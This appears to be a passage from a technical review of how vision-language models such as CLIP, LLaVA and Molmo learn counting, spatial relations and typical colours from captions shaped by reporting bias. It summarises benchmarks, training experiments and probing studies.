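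A model that favors one answer can get even simple questions wrong. Alhamoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, did far worse than people, often because of biases such as a tendency to answer "yes".

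## Counting

Numbers are far more common in captions than negations, but most aren't counts of anything in the picture. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) noticed that digits in web captions, and numbers above ten, mostly belong to dates, times and addresses. Other numbers are measurements or product versions. This helps explain why most LAION captions with a number failed the hand check by Kamath and colleagues.

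Exact counts also become rarer as groups get larger. Paiss and colleagues found that captions for more than six objects usually use "a group of" or "many". "A group of cats" describes both seven cats and twelve, so it can't teach a model to tell them apart. Even "seven cats" teaches little about counting under the ordinary contrastive loss unless the batch contains other photos of cats.

### Teaching CLIP to count

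Paiss and colleagues tried to fix both the data and the loss. They collected web captions with a spelled-out number from "two" to "ten" and ran an object detector on the images. They kept a pair only if the number in the caption equalled the detector's count for the most frequent kind of object. For example, they would keep a caption about three dogs if the detector found three dogs and no more than three of anything else.

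Captions with "two" passed this filter about a thousand times as often as captions with "ten". With such uneven data, a model could do well by always preferring the more common number, whatever the image showed. The researchers therefore took about 37,000 pairs for each number from two to six. For seven to ten, they used every pair they had, from about 7,000 for seven down to 1,500 for ten.

A program then replaced the number in each caption with a random other one, so that "five dogs" might become "eight dogs". These hard negatives go into an extra loss, which the researchers added to CLIP's usual one:

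L_count = −(1/N) Σₖ log [ exp(sₖ) / ( exp(sₖ) + exp(s⁻ₖ) ) ]

Here sₖ is the similarity between image k and its true caption, and s⁻ₖ is the similarity between the same image and the caption with the wrong number. A model that ignores numbers gives both captions the same score, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It can't use the nouns to lower the loss because both captions contain them.

To test the result, the researchers built CountBench, a set of 540 images from LAION-400M with 60 for each number from two to ten. For each image, a model chooses among nine captions that differ only in the number. Good test images were also scarce. The filter found over 158,000 for "two" among some 400 million pairs, but only around 100 for "ten". The table shows accuracy in percent for a small CLIP model, where guessing would score 11.1.

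| Further training | CountBench |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| General web captions | 32.9 |
| General captions and filtered counting captions, ordinary loss | 44.3 |
| General captions and unfiltered captions with numbers, extra loss | 49.8 |
| General captions and filtered counting captions, extra loss | 75.9 |

Accurate counting captions alone added 11 points over training on general captions, and the extra loss with noisy captions added 17. Combining the accurate captions with the extra loss added 43, much more than the sum of the two gains. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about one point, so the model lost little of its existing ability.

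It is less clear that the model learned to count in general. The CountBench images passed the same filter as the training images, and those with many objects often show simple flat arrangements, such as rows of buttons. Paiss and colleagues report that the model makes errors on grids whose layout is typical of another number, which suggests that it partly learned to recognise layouts. They didn't test counts above ten.

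A small replication, *CountCLIP* (2024), used 2,000 counting images instead of about 200,000, and batches of 5 instead of 32,768. Its best version rose from 27.5% before training to a peak of 28.9%, then fell below its starting score. Such tiny batches also weaken CLIP's ordinary loss, so the result is weak evidence against the original method, though it suggests that the method probably needs a lot of data. The method is now mostly of historical interest, since several generative models from 2024 scored around 90% on the shortened CountBench captions that Kamath and colleagues used.

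### More counting questions for LLaVA

Kamath and colleagues tested whether a model improves when counts are as common in its training data as in the captions written under their purpose-made instructions (39%). They took 9,000 questions from TallyQA, an existing dataset of questions about how many objects an image shows, with 1,000 questions for each answer from two to ten. They mixed these with 17,138 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data and trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture once.

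The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of LLaVA's ordinary data, of which about 7% involves counting, raised it to 50.7%. (The paper's main results give the starting score as 48.9% and don't explain the difference.)

The extra counting data therefore added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test questions, and some of that could be chance. People score 100%, so it closed about 8% of the gap that remained after ordinary training. However, the model received very little of this extra training, and it had already learned most of what it knew. The training also used questions and answers, so it doesn't test how much a model can learn from captions.

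The kind of counting data may matter more than the amount. Counts are less than half as common in Molmo's training text as in this mixture, yet Molmo 7B-D scored far higher on the same test. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) note in *HoloCount* that Molmo also learned from its PixMo data to count by pointing at objects, which ties each step of the count to a place in the image.

### Numbers that nobody mentions

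Hardly anyone captions a photo "a dog with four legs", because nearly every dog has four and saying so adds little information. A caption that does mention the number of legs is probably about a dog that has lost one. Generative models have still learned the usual number, most likely from ordinary text, so they can answer "four" correctly on normal photos without counting the legs.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed familiar things in pictures to test whether models count or remember. They made the changes with image generators and drawing programs, checked the pictures by hand, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

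| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 91 animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered points, circles, stripes or curves | 6.1 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Half original, half with the opposite answer | 50.9 |
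| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set they averaged 17.05%, which overstates how well they count because the set includes illusions, yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. People counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

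### Failing to see or failing to look

On the leg questions, 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. The models may have relied on memory, but a model that missed the fifth leg would also answer "four". Better evidence comes from linear probes, which recovered the number of legs from the output of image encoders with 95% accuracy. But probes need access to a model's internals, so they can't have covered the five commercial models that failed the test.

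Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds, for instance leaving only the logo from a photo of a shoe. Across all subjects, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the expected number fell from 76% to 35%. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. Models thus often miscounted even when they no longer gave the expected number, so their reliance on memory had hidden some ordinary counting errors.

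Models apparently guess from anything that makes an answer likely, not only from facts about the world. The researchers invented the grids, so nobody had written about them before, but 43% of the answers still matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 16 newer models, using 554 pairs of images. Each pair shows the same subject with the normal number of some part and with an altered number, such as a cat with one tail and a cat with three. The models chose from four answers, mostly with reasoning switched off. They averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

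Of the wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number, compared with about 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. Most tellingly, models gave the usual number more often for images with parts removed (64% to 67%) than for those with parts added (22% to 36%). Overlooking a leg can't explain why a model answers "four" for a three-legged animal, because that answer includes a leg that isn't there.

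These scores are much higher than the 2.1% that Vo and colleagues found for counting legs, but the tests are too different to compare fairly, since a giraffe with five heads is easier to notice than a dog with five legs.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make models look more carefully:

- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to trigger the usual answer.
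- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Switching on reasoning raised it by 3.8 points on average in the four open models they tested this way.

All of these gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. The researchers didn't test the two commercial models with reasoning, so the results may understate what such models can do.

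Training on unusual counts helps mainly with the kinds of subjects in the training images. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues' test. After training on simple computer drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they scored 22% to 35%. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent. The models seem to have learned something about legs, but not to check other familiar things.

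### How well current models count

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 50 pictures of dots, 90 photos with 2 to 10 objects and 100 photos with 8 to 80 objects. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for six of the models.

| | Dots (up to 60) | Photos, 2–10 objects | Photos, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0 | 88.9 | 52.0 |
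| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.0 | 66.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.0 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 14.0 |

Accuracy varied widely between models. Both Gemini models stayed at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots, while Grok 4.20 did so only up to three. Every model did worse on the photos with 8 to 80 objects than on the dots, and with more than 60 objects the best models were exactly right only about a fifth of the time. The models ran at low reasoning effort and did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, so the best available systems may well count better.

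Plain counting is also the easiest kind for models. Deng and colleagues tested over 20 models on 20 types of counting question and found that accuracy dropped markedly when a question involved comparing or combining groups, or when objects were crowded or had an unusual number of parts.

### Data, resolution or architecture

Low image resolution doesn't seem to be the main problem. Vo and colleagues showed every picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, and found little difference in accuracy. Jia and colleagues let two cheaper models zoom in on parts of an image, which hardly helped either. Tiny details may still matter in some cases, since the models did far worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), which take up more of the picture.

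When the models miscount crowded photos, it is mostly because they skip objects. Jia and colleagues had them place a numbered mark on each object as they counted. In photos with 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 29% of the objects unmarked and marked fewer than 2% twice. The same model can count well over 60 dots, so it probably has trouble telling real, overlapping objects apart rather than counting to large numbers.

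*CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes counting errors in video to image encoders, which learned from image-text pairs that contain almost no information about number. Studies of the models' internals suggest that, at least in simple images, the encoder captures enough information to count and the failure comes later in the model. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images had at most 49 black stones. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones but scored 0% from 50 on, often answering "49".

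A linear probe on the image encoder could still find every stone on boards with up to 120. The researchers' formula added up the stones, so this shows that the encoder detected each one, not that it represented the total. But the model could judge whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a text had characters, with more than 70% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing, so it had some information about quantities it couldn't name.

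El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found that four small open models represent the total internally. Most of their probes recovered the correct number of objects (one to nine) from a single vector in the language model, even though the models often gave a wrong answer. Shifting that vector towards the correct number improved the answers, but this required already knowing the correct number. A more practical method used a probe to detect likely errors and asked the model to try again. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points, though a second guess after a wrong answer would probably help somewhat in any case.

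Pang and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem, because the model never learned a rule that connects quantities in images with number words. Their experiment also supports a more optimistic reading, since the model counted perfectly wherever its training paired images with numbers. But ordinary captions provide very few such pairs, even for a number as small as ten.

The architecture doesn't rule out accurate counting. Vo and colleagues found that models with specific training in counting, such as Molmo-72B and the much smaller Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on their altered images, about twice the score of the five commercial models. Differences in training are therefore the most likely reason some current models can count 150 dots and others only a few, but most developers don't disclose enough about their data to confirm this.

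## Spatial relations

Captions that use a spatial word like "left" often still lack information that a model needs, because the word's meaning depends on choices that speakers make without stating them. Two people will agree on how many dogs are in a photo but may disagree about whether one of the dogs is left of a chair.

### What "left of" leaves open

A writer first chooses which object to locate and which to use as the landmark. Talmy called the located object the figure and the landmark the ground. In "a mug on a table", the mug is the figure and the table is the ground. "A table under a mug" describes the same scene with the roles reversed, but people rarely say it.

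The writer also chooses a frame of reference, the point of view that determines which way is left. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a scene containing a car, a ball and a woman. We see the car from the side, facing the left edge of the picture. The ball is on the far side of the car, and the woman is looking towards the right edge.

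Suppose a photo shows a car facing left, a woman standing in front of it and looking at it, and a ball on the car's far side. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, left of it from the woman's, and right of it from the driver's. "The ball is left of the car" and "the ball is right of the car" are therefore both true captions of the same photo. A model that trains on both gets contradictory evidence unless it can work out whose viewpoint each writer took.

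Linguists call the viewer's frame relative and the car's own frame intrinsic. A third, the absolute frame, uses fixed bearings such as north, and speakers of the Australian language Guugu Yimithirr use only that one. English speakers usually use the viewer's frame when nothing else is specified.

### Early tests of CLIP

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) wanted to use CLIP to find the object described by a phrase such as "the cat to the left of the dog". They first used computer-generated CLEVR scenes to test whether CLIP understood such phrases. CLIP had to choose between "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right" in place of "left". Six CLIP models scored 43% to 53%, where guessing would score 50%. They scored 90% to 96% when the wrong caption instead named an object that was not in the scene.

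Subramanian and colleagues therefore used CLIP only to recognise objects and left the geometry to a rule. Let p(i) be the probability that object i is the cat, and q(j) the probability that object j is the dog. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the centre of object i is to the left of the centre of object j, and 0 otherwise. The score of object i is then

score(i) = p(i) · Σⱼ r(i, j) · q(j)

Suppose a picture shows cat A, a dog and cat B, from left to right. For "the cat", CLIP gives cat B a slightly higher probability (p = 0.50) than cat A (0.45), and the dog gets 0.05. For "the dog", q is 0.90 for the dog and 0.05 for each cat. Cat B has nothing to its right, so its score is 0. The dog scores 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and cat A scores 0.45 × (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.43, so the rule selects the correct cat. As with the formulas for negation, the logic comes from outside CLIP.

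A year later, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tested models on real photos. They took 820 photos of household objects in controlled positions, grouped in sets of four. In about half of the 205 sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the rest, it is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a tabletop. Some arrangements are deliberately unusual, such as a dog standing on a table. For each photo, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition, and "left" always means the viewer's left.

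Sets of matching photos allow stricter scoring. A model that always answers "on" is right for one photo in four, so Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model got both photos of an opposite pair right, or all four photos of a set. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 16 and 1 set in 256 right. All the models did very poorly on both measures, and some gave the same one or two prepositions for every photo.

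The table gives the percentage of individual photos that each model got right, for some of the 18 models. COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial are larger tests that the researchers made from existing photos. Each photo in them has two captions to choose from.

| | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
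| NegCLIP | 34.4 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| XVLM 16M | 41.9 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| BLIP trained to answer questions | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| People (estimate) | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

They also tested whether CLIP's image embeddings represent "on" the same way for different objects. If so, taking the vector for a mug on a table, subtracting the vector for a mug under the table and adding the vector for a bowl under the table should give roughly the vector for a bowl on the table. Out of four photos of the bowl, the correct one was closest to the result in only 9% of cases. Random choice would score 25%, so the result probably tended to stay close to the vector for the bowl under the table. The same test with coloured objects worked 61% of the time.

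### Prepositions that follow from the nouns

Kamath and colleagues searched LAION for an explanation and found that spatial prepositions are rare in its captions, which their later count confirmed. The captions that do contain one are often poor examples. Some don't refer to the picture, such as a meme about a bus "coming up right behind you". Others are ambiguous because they could be written from the perspective of the viewer or of a person in the photo. The same preposition can also describe scenes that look very different, such as a ball under a desk and a ball under water.

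Many prepositions are also easy to guess from the nouns, as in "a house above water". Suppose that in 1,000 captions about a poster and a bed, 999 use "above" and one uses "under". A generative model that ignores the arrangement and gives "above" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss on that word of

−(0.999 log 0.999 + 0.001 log 0.001) = 0.008

The model could lower its loss by at most 0.008 by using the poster's position. If both arrangements were equally common, it could lower the loss by log 2 = 0.69, almost 90 times as much. The possible reduction is even smaller for CLIP, since its batches will rarely contain another picture of a poster and a bed. The model learns from the caption what a bedroom with a poster looks like, but hardly anything about "above".

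Writers tend to leave out "left of" when they caption a picture of a cat and a dog, though it would be informative because the two have no usual arrangement. Captions thus tend to include a preposition only when it is redundant and a model can learn little from it. Unusual arrangements are also rare in the pictures themselves. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues searched Google Images for a mug under a table and found no accurate results.

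If this account is right, models should guess more about up and down, where gravity makes one arrangement normal, than about left and right. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 14 generative models that found this pattern. Replacing the image with a blank one showed that the capable models had used the image for left and right but relied largely on expectations for vertical relations.

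CLIP may represent some spatial information that it doesn't connect to the usual words. "Background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION captions, about four times as often as all the prepositions in the search combined. Kamath and colleagues asked two CLIP models trained on LAION which of two objects was behind the other. The models were right 52% of the time when the captions used "behind" and 67% when they used "in the background". The more common word therefore helped, although many LAION captions use it to describe plain coloured backgrounds.

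Further training helped less. On 4 million LAION pairs that contain prepositions, a small CLIP model improved from 31.0% to only 33.1% on What'sUp. The researchers then added hard negatives with the opposite preposition. The model learned to narrow the choice to the true caption and its opposite, but not to choose correctly between them, and its loss stayed at about 5.0. This suggests that a harder objective isn't enough when the captions are ambiguous. However, a model that split its probability evenly between two captions would have a loss of only 0.69, so the training itself may also have had a problem.

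### Taking another point of view

Lee and colleagues tested whether nine generative models could switch between frames of reference. In computer-generated scenes, a ball moves around another object in steps of 10 degrees, and the model answers questions such as "From the woman's viewpoint, is the ball to the left of the car?"

GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question specified the camera's viewpoint. For the other two viewpoints it averaged about 51%, and the other models were also near the 50% expected from guessing. Several models scored exactly 47.2%, the score for answering "yes" to every question. One of them, GLaMM, still gave "yes" a higher probability when the ball was in roughly the right place, so accuracy alone can miss some spatial knowledge.

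Lee and colleagues suspect that reporting bias is why models fail to reason about a scene from another viewpoint. People naturally describe pictures from their own viewpoint, so captions provide little practice with others. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the captions, and models might fail simply because imagining a scene from a different position is harder.

Languages also differ in how they apply the viewer's frame to an object without a front, such as a ball. In English, the side nearer to the viewer is the front. Hausa speakers usually treat the far side as the front, as if the ball faced the same way they do. Tamil speakers treat the ball as if it faced them, so its left is on the viewer's right.

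To find out which convention GPT-4o follows, Lee and colleagues compared its probability of "yes" with a reference curve:

λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1)/2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the direction in question. The curve is 1 if the ball is exactly in that direction, 0.5 if it is at a right angle and 0 if it is in the opposite direction. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the curve and the model's rescaled probabilities, times 100, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

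| | Questions in English | In Tamil | In Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English convention | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil convention | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Hausa convention | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

A model that followed the English convention with complete certainty would score about 35 in the first row and 57 in the other two. GPT-4o comes close to these scores in English and stays fairly close in Tamil and Hausa. The researchers tested 109 languages and found a preference for the viewer's frame in nearly all of them. They point out that developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated captions, which would carry over English conventions.

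The evidence for Tamil and Hausa is less clear than it looks. The questions were machine-translated, and the scenes showed cars, chairs and other objects that have their own fronts, for which speakers may follow different rules. Lee and colleagues also took the human conventions from earlier linguistic research rather than asking speakers about these pictures.

### What current models can do

Leading generative models now do well on simple left-right questions from the viewer's position. Several models from 2024 scored above 90% on the half of What'sUp that Kamath and colleagues used in their 2026 study. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93.0% of questions about real images, which covered seven categories, including left and right.

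Cui and colleagues investigated how three small open models tell left from right. Image encoders give each patch of a picture a code for its row and column. They mirrored the column codes without moving any pixels, so that a patch on the far left had the code for the far right. On 84% to 93% of left-right questions, the models then gave the same answer as they did for a picture that was actually mirrored. Scrambling the codes at random also changed many answers, but the share that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the scrambled codes reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it.

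These models therefore seem to rely heavily on the codes, which are the same for every kind of object. That may be why left and right from the viewer's position are fairly easy to learn. Most of the remaining errors involved figure and ground, because the models gave the same answer whichever of the two objects the question asked about.

Depth is harder, and scores vary between tests. *Geo3R* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash order objects by depth correctly about 92% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on a similar task in *FlowBench*. Models sometimes treat whatever is higher in the picture as farther away, which is often right for objects on the ground but not for a lamp hanging near the camera.

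Models compare distances much better than they estimate them. In *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B scored 87.8% on multiple-choice questions about distance and 47.7% when it had to give a number, although part of this gap arises because guessing raises multiple-choice scores. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that ten newer models misjudged distances by 12% to 48% on average. They misjudged object sizes by only 5% to 19% on average, perhaps because models learn from text how big a chair usually is. Each of these averages comes from only nine questions.

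Changes of viewpoint remain the clearest weakness. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 91% on taking another perspective and GPT-5.4 scored 31%, though the test seems to have had only about 35 questions, judging by the percentages. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on ViewSpatial, a perspective-taking benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0%. But GPT-6 Astra did better from the viewpoint of a person in the scene (60.6%) than from the camera's (53.2%), so the change of viewpoint can't be the benchmark's only difficulty.

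Fu and colleagues also probed what small open models represent while answering. When the researchers rotated the decoded scene to the new viewpoint themselves, the result gave the right relation between two objects in 95% of cases. The models' own representation of the new viewpoint contained that relation in only 33% to 47% of cases. The models encoded where objects were from the camera's position but mostly failed to convert this to another viewpoint.

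### Where the gains came from

The best clues to what produced these gains come from open models, and most of them suggest that the cause was training data that record positions directly. Among the models that Kamath and colleagues tested in 2023 without task-specific training, XVLM did best. They think this is because it learned to match text with marked boxes in the image as well as with the whole image, but its architecture also differs from CLIP's. The coordinates in Molmo's training data probably helped that model too.

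Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 300,000 examples, many of them captions that a program had written from the bounding boxes of labelled objects. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 63.9% on COCO-spatial and from 46.9% to 59.5% on GQA-spatial, but fell from 31.0% to 26.7% on What'sUp. The model had apparently learned something about ordinary photos that didn't carry over to unusual arrangements.

Other researchers use simulated rooms, where the position of every object is known. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a training set of this kind, in which the model also learns from an image showing the scene from a new viewpoint. Fu and colleagues train a model to represent the 3D positions of each image patch and each camera. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B, in percent. MindCube-Tiny tests whether a model can combine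 several views of a scene.

| Further training | MindCube-Tiny | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Written reasoning and answers | 72.8 | 44.6 |
| The same, plus rewards for correct answers | 76.8 | 47.8 |
| Written reasoning, answers and 3D positions | 82.3 | 46.2 |
| The same, plus rewards for correct answers | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, for comparison | 84.2 | 57.0 |

Text alone accounts for most of the improvement on MindCube-Tiny, so language can teach a good deal about space if it contains the right information. However, the training data included questions from the same source as MindCube-Tiny. On ViewSpatial, which was not a source of training data, text helped much less, and most of the gain came from combining 3D positions with rewards.

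Whether such training counts as language supervision depends on the form of the data. A caption that a program writes from box coordinates is text, and the model learns from it as from any other caption. But the program always includes the position, whereas a person would include it only if it seemed worth mentioning. The 3D positions that Fu and colleagues use are not language.

Training a model on one spatial skill also doesn't guarantee that it will learn another. *Geo3R* reports that SenseNova-SI, a model given special spatial training, scored 82.7% on estimating distance but only 22.7% on one of the viewpoint tasks.

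## Typical colours and unmentioned ethnicity

Reporting bias is clearest for properties that everyone expects. Almost everyone knows that ripe bananas are yellow, so hardly anyone says it. Vision models still learn the usual colours of things fairly well. People who describe images also often leave out a person's ethnicity when that person belongs to the majority, and this may influence which faces a model matches with the word "person".

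### Colours in text without pictures

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) compared what people write with what they see. They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and averaged the ratings to give each object a distribution over colours. The distribution for a lemon is 73% yellow. They then divided the objects into 198 with one typical colour, 208 with a few, and 115 that can have any colour, such as shirts and cars.

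In the Google Books corpus, a colour word comes directly before the name of an object 5.6% of the time in the first group, 9.7% in the second and 20.3% in the third. So people name colours less often when the reader can guess them. For example, "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues then used language models trained only on text to fill in the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". For objects with one typical colour, the models' answers had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings and 0.63 with the word counts from Google Books. The answers therefore matched what people write more closely than what people see. But the correlations with human ratings were only slightly higher for the other two groups, at 0.42 and 0.43. If reporting bias were the main problem, we would expect a larger difference. Rank correlation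 may hide some of the difference, because it gives the order of a lemon's ten unusual colours as much weight as the fact that yellow comes first.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models recover some unstated facts. Compared with raw word counts, the models gave better estimates of how often people blink and eat, but worse estimates for breathing and thinking. They also overestimated how often people die.

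Shwartz and Choi hid the colour words in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The language model BERT-large guessed 56% of them correctly, and further training on over a million similar sentences raised this to 70%. A guess counted as correct if it matched the word Wikipedia's writers had used, so a model could raise its score by copying their bias. For "The ... banana is tasty", neither of the two large models tested had yellow among its top three colours before the extra training, and both ranked green first afterwards.

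### Text encoders that learned with pictures

CLIP's text encoder does better, even without an image. Paik and colleagues froze several models and trained a small neural network to predict the human colour ratings from each model's embedding of an object's name. With 311 training objects, the average correlation between predictions and ratings for new objects was 0.64 using CLIP's embeddings, 0.55 using RoBERTa's and 0.54 using GPT-2's. With only 13 training objects, CLIP's lead over RoBERTa shrank to 0.03 (0.46 against 0.43).

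Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Is BERT Blind?*, used a test that needs no training. They compared CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a picture of a ... banana" with its embedding of the same phrase after inserting each of nine colours. They took the colour that changed the embedding least as CLIP's answer. The text-only models instead filled in the blank, as they were trained to do. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers with the best of ten phrasings.

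| | 52 everyday words | 15 fruits and vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text only) | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| RoBERTa-large (text only) | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| CLIP | 84.3 | 80.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| FLAVA | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| Most common colour word in LAION captions | 54.9 | 71.4 |

The last row tests another explanation, that captions state typical colours more often than books do. Alper and colleagues searched LAION-2B, the training set of OpenCLIP, for colour words directly before each single-word noun on the two lists. The most common colour word was green for bananas, black for cherries and swans, and white for wood. A program that always gave each noun's most common colour would get 54.9% of the everyday words right, far below OpenCLIP's 94.1%.

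The fruit and vegetable list provides little support, since a gap of 8.6 points there is only one or two items. Averaged over all ten phrasings, OpenCLIP scored 66% on this list, lower than the caption counts would give, and 77% on the everyday words, still well above 54.9%. The search also missed captions that mention the colour elsewhere, as in "bananas, ripe and yellow", so OpenCLIP may have learned a little more from the text than the counts suggest.

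### How a model can learn an unstated colour

Suppose 1,000 captions mention bananas. Ten say "yellow banana" and 43 say "green banana", the same ratio as in Google Books. The other 947 just say "banana" and accompany photos of ripe fruit. For a model trained only on the text, green makes up 43 of the 53 colour mentions, or 81%. For a model also trained on the photos, 957 of the bananas are yellow and the 43 captions that say "green" accompany green fruit, so the same skewed wording does much less harm.

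The model can still learn what "yellow" refers to from other objects. People mention the colour of scooters, raincoats and flowers because these come in many colours. Yellow looks much the same on all of them and on a banana, so the text encoder can learn to place "yellow" near pictures of yellow things. It also learns to place "banana" near pictures of bananas, which are usually yellow. The two words can therefore end up close together even if no caption contains both.

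This account fits the results, but neither study tested it, for example by training a model without captions that mention yellow bananas. The account is also consistent with Kamath and colleagues' argument that colours are easy to learn because each example helps with the next.

### Purple lemons

A model can associate lemons with yellow and still get the colour of a particular lemon wrong. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photos of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose among five colours to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ...". CLIP chose the right colour 93% of the time when the picture showed a single object. When it showed two, CLIP chose the right colour 1% of the time and the other object's colour, such as purple for a lemon next to an aubergine, 93% of the time.

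Yamada and colleagues think this happens because the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, so adding "purple" explains more of what is left. A simple invented model shows how this could work. Let a vector record four features: yellow, lemon shape, purple and aubergine shape. Because lemons are normally yellow, the word "lemon" has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). "Yellow" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "purple" is (0, 0, 1, 0). A caption's vector is the sum of its words, so "yellow lemon" is (2, 1, 0, 0) and "purple lemon" is (1, 1, 1, 0). A picture of a lemon and an aubergine is (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine similarities are

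"yellow lemon": 3/(√4 · √5) = 0.67

"purple lemon": 3/(√4 · √3) = 0.87

For a picture of a lemon alone, (1, 1, 0, 0), the same calculation gives 0.95 for "yellow lemon" and 0.82 for "purple lemon", so the model gets the colour right.

For a picture of a red lemon and a green aubergine, this model predicts the same score, 0.58, for "red lemon" and "green lemon", because the word "lemon" accounts for neither colour. Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of oddly coloured fruit and vegetables. With two objects, CLIP gave the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time, which is roughly chance between the two. With one object, it was right about 80% of the time. CLIP can therefore usually identify a lone lemon as red, despite all the yellow lemons in its training data, but it has difficulty linking each colour to the right object when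 there are two, as in the binding tests.

The error was less common in models that write text. With two normally coloured objects, OFA, which learned only by generating text, gave the right colour 86% of the time and the other object's colour 8% of the time. BLIP-2's text-writing versions fell between OFA and CLIP. These models differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reduced the error. Larger CLIP encoders didn't help. All nine tested scored between 1% and 12%.

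Yamada and colleagues also added layers to CLIP that process the image and text together, and trained these layers to answer questions about photos. On the oddly coloured pairs, this model was right 22% of the time and gave the other object's colour 8% of the time. About 70% of the time, it named a colour that neither object had. The researchers suggest that it had learned which colours objects usually have and gave those instead. But with normally coloured pairs, where the usual colour is the right answer, the model was right only 35% of the time, so it must have made other errors too.

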